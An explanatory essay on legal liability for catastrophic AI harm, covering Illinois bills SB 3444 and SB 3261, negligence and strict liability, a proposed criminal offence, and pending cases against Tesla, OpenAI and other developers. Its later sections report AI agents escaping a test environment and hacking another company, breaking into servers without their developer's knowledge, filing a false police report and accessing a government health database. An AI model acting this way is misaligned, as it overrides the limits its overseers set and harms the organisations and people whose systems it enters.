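In February 2026 an Illinois senator introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill backed by OpenAI that would have blocked most lawsuits over the worst AI accidents. Under the bill, a developer is not liable for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as it published a safety protocol, followed it before releasing the model, and published a summary of its test results. A critical harm kills or seriously injures at least 100 people, or does at least $1 billion of property damage. It must also involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that, without meaningful human intervention, does something that would be a crime if a human did it.

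SB 3444 could have removed a developer's liability for negligence once the harm was large enough. Suppose a developer carelessly leaves out a test that its protocol doesn't mention, then releases a model that helps a terrorist make nerve gas. If the gas killed 99 people and injured nobody else, their families could sue the developer for negligence. If it killed 100, the developer would owe nothing to any of their families under the bill. By contrast, the Hand formula requires a developer to take more care as the possible harm grows.

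An OpenAI spokesperson defended the bill as a way to reduce serious risks while still getting the technology to people and businesses (Munis 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). A liability shield with demanding conditions can make sense because it gives companies a strong reason to meet them, but this bill's conditions were not demanding. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of how the developer tests for danger and responds to it, and the developer could redact trade secrets. The developer could also skip publication if it did not reasonably foresee that a new model would be materially different from one it had already evaluated. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung 2024) warns that even a well-designed shield gives companies little reason to do more than its conditions require, which could freeze safety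 practices while people still know little about how to make AI safe.

The bill did not define "recklessly". If judges gave the word its meaning in the Model Penal Code, a developer that never noticed an obvious danger would be safe from lawsuits. The test results that earned a developer the shield could also prove that it knew of a danger, and it would then lose the shield. A developer would therefore do best to run only the tests it had promised.

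Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the bill set the bar "very low", because the defendant's state of mind typically doesn't matter when an activity is highly dangerous. Anthropic opposed the bill too, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That was an exaggeration, since developers would still have been liable for reckless harm and for anything below the threshold.

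Anthropic supported a different bill in the Illinois General Assembly, SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. It prohibits a large developer from using or deploying a frontier model if doing so would pose an "unreasonable catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. This is close to a negligence standard because the state does not have to prove that the developer was aware of the risk, but it applies before anyone gets hurt.

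But the penalty was at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general could sue for it. (Munis reported that developers would also be liable for injuries to children, but the bill as introduced gave victims no new right to sue.) The two bills were therefore less directly opposed than the companies' dispute over them suggests. SB 3261 dealt with which risks developers may take and left existing tort law alone, while SB 3444 dealt with who bears the loss afterwards.

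Neither bill appears to have become law. The Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), and FastDemocracy's *SB 3261* (2026) shows Anthropic's preferred bill still in the Senate a week earlier. In July the governor signed a different bill, SB 315, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and, from 2028, pay for an annual independent audit. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows that the law creates no private right of action, so people harmed by a model in Illinois must still rely mainly on ordinary tort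 law.

### Reasonable care in a young industry

Ordinary tort law already requires AI developers to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage property. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine researchers who ask a new model to write a computer worm, to see whether it can. The worm escapes from a badly sealed test environment and damages millions of machines. The machines' owners could sue for negligence without any new statute.

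It is much less clear what claimants would have to prove. In an older industry, courts can begin with what other companies do. A surgeon who leaves out a step that every other surgeon takes will probably lose in court. But custom is only evidence of reasonable care. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case that Learned Hand decided fifteen years before he wrote his formula. The case concerned a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs did not carry one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo lost without it.

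Industry custom is a particularly weak guide to the care that AI developers owe. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and they compete with one another, so each has a reason to cut any precaution that the others don't take. If judges deferred to the resulting custom, developers would set their own legal standard. Judges could turn to expert witnesses, but many of the leading experts work for these companies or are close to people who do.

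Legislators are starting to provide another standard. Illinois, California and New York now have laws for frontier developers based on the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The California State Senate explains that California's law imposes no new liability for harm that AI causes, but such laws can still matter in a negligence case. Courts often treat violating a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence, and sometimes as conclusive. Compliance usually helps a defendant but doesn't guarantee a win. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards, such as the federal government's framework for managing AI risk, can carry legal weight in the same way.

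Where there is no useful custom or statute, jurors may have to compare costs and risks themselves. Suppose another month of testing would have cost a developer $200 million and prevented a cyberattack that did $3 billion of damage. Under the Hand formula, the developer should have done the testing if the chance of the attack was more than 1 in 15. Nobody outside the company is likely to have a good estimate of that chance. The jurors also know that the attack happened, and Kneer and Machery's experiments suggest that this will lead them to overestimate how likely it was. A vague standard could therefore be harsh on developers as well as lenient.

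Victims also have to prove that the carelessness caused their injuries. Someone whose bank details are stolen may never find out that the thief used AI, let alone which model. Even a victim who knows which model was involved can lose. Suppose a developer negligently releases a model without a filter that would have stopped 40% of the terrorists who tried to misuse it. Any given attacker would more likely than not have got past the filter, so if courts apply the usual standard of proof, every victim loses, including those the filter would have protected.

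Developers can also argue that the terrorist, not the company, caused the harm. Courts tend to accept this argument only if the misuse was unforeseeable, which is hard for a company to claim when its own executives have warned of such attacks. But judges have some freedom to decide what counts as foreseeable, and they have sometimes protected manufacturers, including gun makers, from liability for predictable misuse.

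Negligence law discourages candour in much the same way as recklessness does, because a company's records of a danger can help show that it should have done more. van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislators could require developers to investigate and document risks, or make such records count as evidence of care. Legislators could also make developers strictly liable for some risks, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness.

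### Paying without proof of fault

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, prefers strict liability. Slabe (2026) explains in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that Weil puts developing frontier AI in the same class of dangerous activities as keeping wild animals. Under strict liability, someone who keeps a tiger must pay if it mauls a neighbour, however strong the cage was.

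Judges could adopt strict liability without new legislation, by deciding that frontier AI development is abnormally dangerous. It arguably fits the Restatement's definition, since few companies do it and nobody can remove all the danger by being careful. But courts are reluctant to classify more activities this way. They also usually decline to apply strict liability to a dangerous object after its maker has sold it, and developers let millions of people use their models.

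The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about risks from AI, published a model bill for state legislatures in July 2026. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* declares frontier development abnormally dangerous and makes developers liable for catastrophic harm "without regard to fault, negligence, recklessness, or intent". Harm is catastrophic if it includes at least 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries or more than $1 billion of property damage within a year, or if it significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. By contrast, SB 3444 would have stopped victims from suing over negligence once harm passed a threshold that was nearly the same for deaths and property damage.

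If several developers contributed to a model, victims could recover the full amount from any of them. A developer that releases a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run and modify it, would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes over the next five years. Universities, ordinary users and independent companies that build products on the model would be exempt. A developer could not defend itself by saying that the model acted autonomously. California has already ruled out that defence in AB 316, as a letter from the University of San Diego (2025) explains, but victims there must still prove whatever fault the law otherwise requires.

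The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the relevant decisions are hidden inside a few companies. This is a good reason for strict liability, and the bill would also make causation easier to prove. Families of people killed in the terrorist attack would need to prove only that the model caused the deaths, not that a better filter would have prevented them. They would still have to show that the terrorist used the model and that it made a difference.

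Fletcher's theory also implies that AI developers should pay even if they were careful, because they may expose the public to far more danger than the public exposes them to. Under this rule, developers would lose less by keeping honest records, because victims could recover compensation without those records.

The main objection to strict liability is that developers receive only part of the benefit from their models. Suppose a new model would be worth $30 billion to the public, of which its developer would keep $5 billion, and the expected harm is $8 billion even after every sensible precaution. The model does far more good than harm, but a strictly liable developer would expect to lose $3 billion by releasing it. Under negligence, a careful developer would release it and the victims would bear the loss. Slabe thinks this distinguishes AI from activities such as moving nuclear waste, which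 serves a single purpose. The objection is weaker against the model bill, which would leave developers liable only for negligence in smaller accidents. It also does not justify leaving victims of a beneficial technology to bear their losses, and a government could subsidise useful models instead.

### When the damage exceeds the company's assets

Neither strict liability nor negligence can make a company pay more than it has, and this problem is most serious for the largest disasters. Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion and has no insurance. Its new model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster, and a safeguard would remove that chance. Suppose also that victims always win in court and that a death again counts as a $10 million loss.

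| Size of the disaster | Expected harm (the most the safeguard is worth) | Expected damages (the most the developer would pay for it) |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 million | $10 million |
| $100 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| $10 trillion (a million deaths) | $10 billion | $100 million |
| $80,000 trillion (everyone dies) | $80 trillion | Nothing |

Liability works well up to $100 billion. Beyond that, the developer has no further reason to be careful, because it cannot go bankrupt twice. If the disaster would kill a million people, a safeguard that costs $1 billion prevents ten times that much expected harm, but the developer would spend no more than $100 million on it. Nobody could collect damages after an extinction. (Executives would not want to die either, but that is a reason for care with or without liability.)

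Changing the grade of fault does not solve this problem, because the grade affects how often victims win, and the table already assumes they always do.

Weil proposed a partial solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would award punitive damages after a smaller accident that the developer can pay for, if the accident suggests that the developer also risked a disaster it could not pay for. The awards would not require malice or recklessness. They would make up for injurers who could not pay if they were caught, much as Polinsky and Shavell's multiplier makes up for injurers who are not caught.

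In the example of the million deaths, the developer should face an expected cost of $10 billion but faces only $100 million, a gap of $9.9 billion. Suppose the same flaw also has a 1-in-10 chance of causing a $50 million accident. Punitive damages of $99 billion after that accident would close the gap, since a tenth of $99 billion is $9.9 billion, and the developer could just about pay them.

If the smaller accident had only a 1-in-100 chance of happening, closing the gap would take $990 billion in punitive damages, about ten times what the developer owns. The method works only for disasters that are likely to follow frequent, less costly accidents. Jurors would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that had not happened, and experts' estimates of such chances differ by factors of thousands. Even $99 billion would be 1,980 times the compensation for a $50 million accident, and the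 US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards above nine times compensation would be constitutional.

The proposal is unusual because it would make developers pay for creating a risk rather than for causing harm. Carol, who drove home safely on failing brakes, would owe nothing in an ordinary civil court. Similarly, a developer whose flawed model did minor damage but narrowly avoided a disaster would ordinarily owe nothing for the disaster, but Weil would make it pay for having risked one. Alexander and Ferzan might approve of ignoring luck in this way, but not of punishing a developer that was unaware of the risk.

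Legislators could also make developers buy insurance. An insurer that has to cover a disaster has reason to demand safeguards and charge careless companies more. But insurers usually cap what they will pay, and Anthropic has told investors that an AI catastrophe could be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. The same problem arose with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires nuclear plant operators to carry insurance and caps their liability, but Kierans and colleagues point out that this cap does not limit the harm an accident can cause.

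For disasters on this scale, rules that apply before a release matter more than the choice between negligence and strict liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over tort law if they could have only one. They also note that liability relies on each company's own view of the risk. The companies most eager to release a model will tend to be those that have most underestimated its danger, so the threat of damages has the least effect on the companies that most need deterring. A ban on unreasonable catastrophic risk, like the one in SB 3261, would not depend on the developer's own estimate, but a $1 million penalty would hardly deter a company worth $100 billion.

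### A crime of failing to prevent harm

Damages also have no effect if victims choose not to sue. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked another company, which then worked with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing. Darryl Slabe, a former lawyer who advised on workplace manslaughter laws in Australia, thinks such cases show a gap in criminal law. A human hacker would have committed several crimes, but an AI agent is not a legal person, and a company can usually be guilty only through a human who works for it.

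Slabe proposes a new offence that would require prosecutors to prove that an AI system caused harm above some threshold and that the defendant had developed and deployed it. Internal use would count as deployment. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions. Slabe modelled this on a 2023 British law under which a large organisation is guilty if someone associated with it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

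Slabe calls this a negligence offence with the burden of proof reversed. If the evidence about a developer's care is evenly balanced, a victim who sues for negligence loses, but under this offence the developer would be convicted. Developers would therefore have a reason to keep good records for their defence, and a company that had cancelled its safety tests would have little evidence of care to show a jury.

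The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would instead treat AI systems as employees, so that companies would be responsible for what the systems do. Slabe objects that a company would then be equally guilty however good its safeguards were. Courts would also have to decide what counts as an AI system's state of mind, perhaps by looking for patterns in the harm it has caused. Under the offence Slabe proposes, they would need to judge only the company's precautions.

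Slabe supports strict liability for compensation but not for serious crimes. A conviction is supposed to express condemnation, and it would express much less if a court could convict a company that had done everything right. The Model Penal Code's drafters reasoned similarly when they limited strict liability to minor violations.

But the Code also requires a gross deviation before negligence becomes criminal, and Slabe's offence would not. A developer could be convicted for the sort of lapse that normally leads only to damages. Slabe replies that a responsible developer would have little to worry about, but no one can say in advance which precautions a jury would find reasonable. Industry custom is still new, so a careful developer might be convicted because it could not prove that it had taken enough care.

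The table applies four of these rules to three developers after a disaster that kills 200 people. The assumptions are that the disaster meets SB 3444's definition of a critical harm, causation is clear, and all three developers published the safety reports SB 3444 required.

| | Tested thoroughly but missed a flaw | Left out a test for fear of the result | Sincerely dismissed an obvious danger |
|---|---|---|---|
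| SB 3444 (recklessness) | Not liable | Probably liable | Probably not liable |
| Ordinary tort law (negligence) | Not liable | Liable | Liable |
| Model bill (strict liability) | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Slabe's offence | Acquitted if it can prove its care | Convicted | Convicted |

The case of the developer that dismissed the danger is the strongest argument against SB 3444. Alexander and Ferzan's is the only main theory of culpability on which that developer is not culpable, and it concerns who deserves punishment, not who should pay for a disaster. Their view that negligence doesn't deserve prison is no reason to leave 200 families without compensation.

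Criminal penalties could also deter executives whose company cannot pay for the harm it risks. Posner gives much the same reason for imprisoning murderers instead of only fining them. The Australian laws that Slabe worked on allow up to 25 years in prison for officers whose negligence causes a death at work. Slabe's AI offence, however, applies to companies. A court could order a convicted developer to withdraw a model or accept a supervised safety programme, though only after the model had done serious harm.

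### The cases now in court

No court has yet decided whether a frontier developer is liable for a catastrophe. The closest case so far concerns a car crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV.

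In August 2025 jurors in *Benavides v. Tesla* found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. They ordered Tesla to pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The plaintiffs sought compensation on the ground that the car was defective. Punitive damages required much more, because Florida law allows them only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence. It defines gross negligence as carelessness so extreme that it amounts to conscious disregard or indifference to people's safety, which is close to recklessness.

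Tesla answered that McGee alone was at fault and that the car had no defect, CBT News reports. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal was still pending in August. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. Business groups led by the Chamber of Commerce argue that product liability law should not require a carmaker to install safety features that are not standard in the industry, according to the summary in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). Hand rejected a similar argument from custom about tugboat radios.

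The verdict suggests that jurors are willing to find a technology company grossly at fault even when a human made the most obvious mistake. It is weaker evidence of how jurors would judge a catastrophe, because these jurors could follow each step from the car's design to the crash. That would be much harder if a model had helped somebody make a weapon.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the appeal court to throw out the verdict against Tesla or at least cut the punitive damages to three times compensation, about $128 million, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. He has been much tougher on OpenAI. *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) reports that he sued the company on 1 June 2026, having earlier opened an investigation that he expanded to consider criminal charges. No charges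 appear to have followed.

The lawsuit, which also names Sam Altman, accuses OpenAI of spurring young people to commit crimes and violence, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. On 28 September Florida's attorney general, Uthmeier, asked a state court in Highlands County to bar minors from ChatGPT and to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent guardrails. He cited incidents in which OpenAI's systems had broken into other organisations' servers, sometimes without the company's knowledge (Sutton, 2026, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*).

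If OpenAI doesn't know what its systems are doing, it is harder to call the company reckless about any one break-in, but the company could look more negligent for failing to watch its systems. Once it has learned of several break-ins, it can no longer say that it was unaware of the risk of another.

The broadest case began on 12 November, when four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI company in San Francisco to stop all five from developing or deploying new models. The non-profits allege that the companies have broken California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's property, such as computers (ABC News, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026).

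CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026) reports on a complaint in which the Irreplaceable Education Fund and other non-profits accuse the companies of acting knowingly. The groups allege that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems, and list incidents such as a false report to the Philadelphia police and unauthorised access to an Australian government health database. Even if all of this is true, that does not show that the companies know, in the Model Penal Code's sense, that a catastrophe will happen. It would make them reckless at most, like the driver who knows that her brakes are bad.

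The plaintiffs may not need to prove even recklessness, because California courts generally do not require proof of intent or negligence under the unfair competition law, and the plaintiffs are asking for an order to stop rather than damages. Such an order would apply before the harm, so it would also avoid the problem of companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause. But the judge would have to decide whether the danger justifies halting a whole industry, using the same disputed estimates that make a criminal conviction so unlikely.
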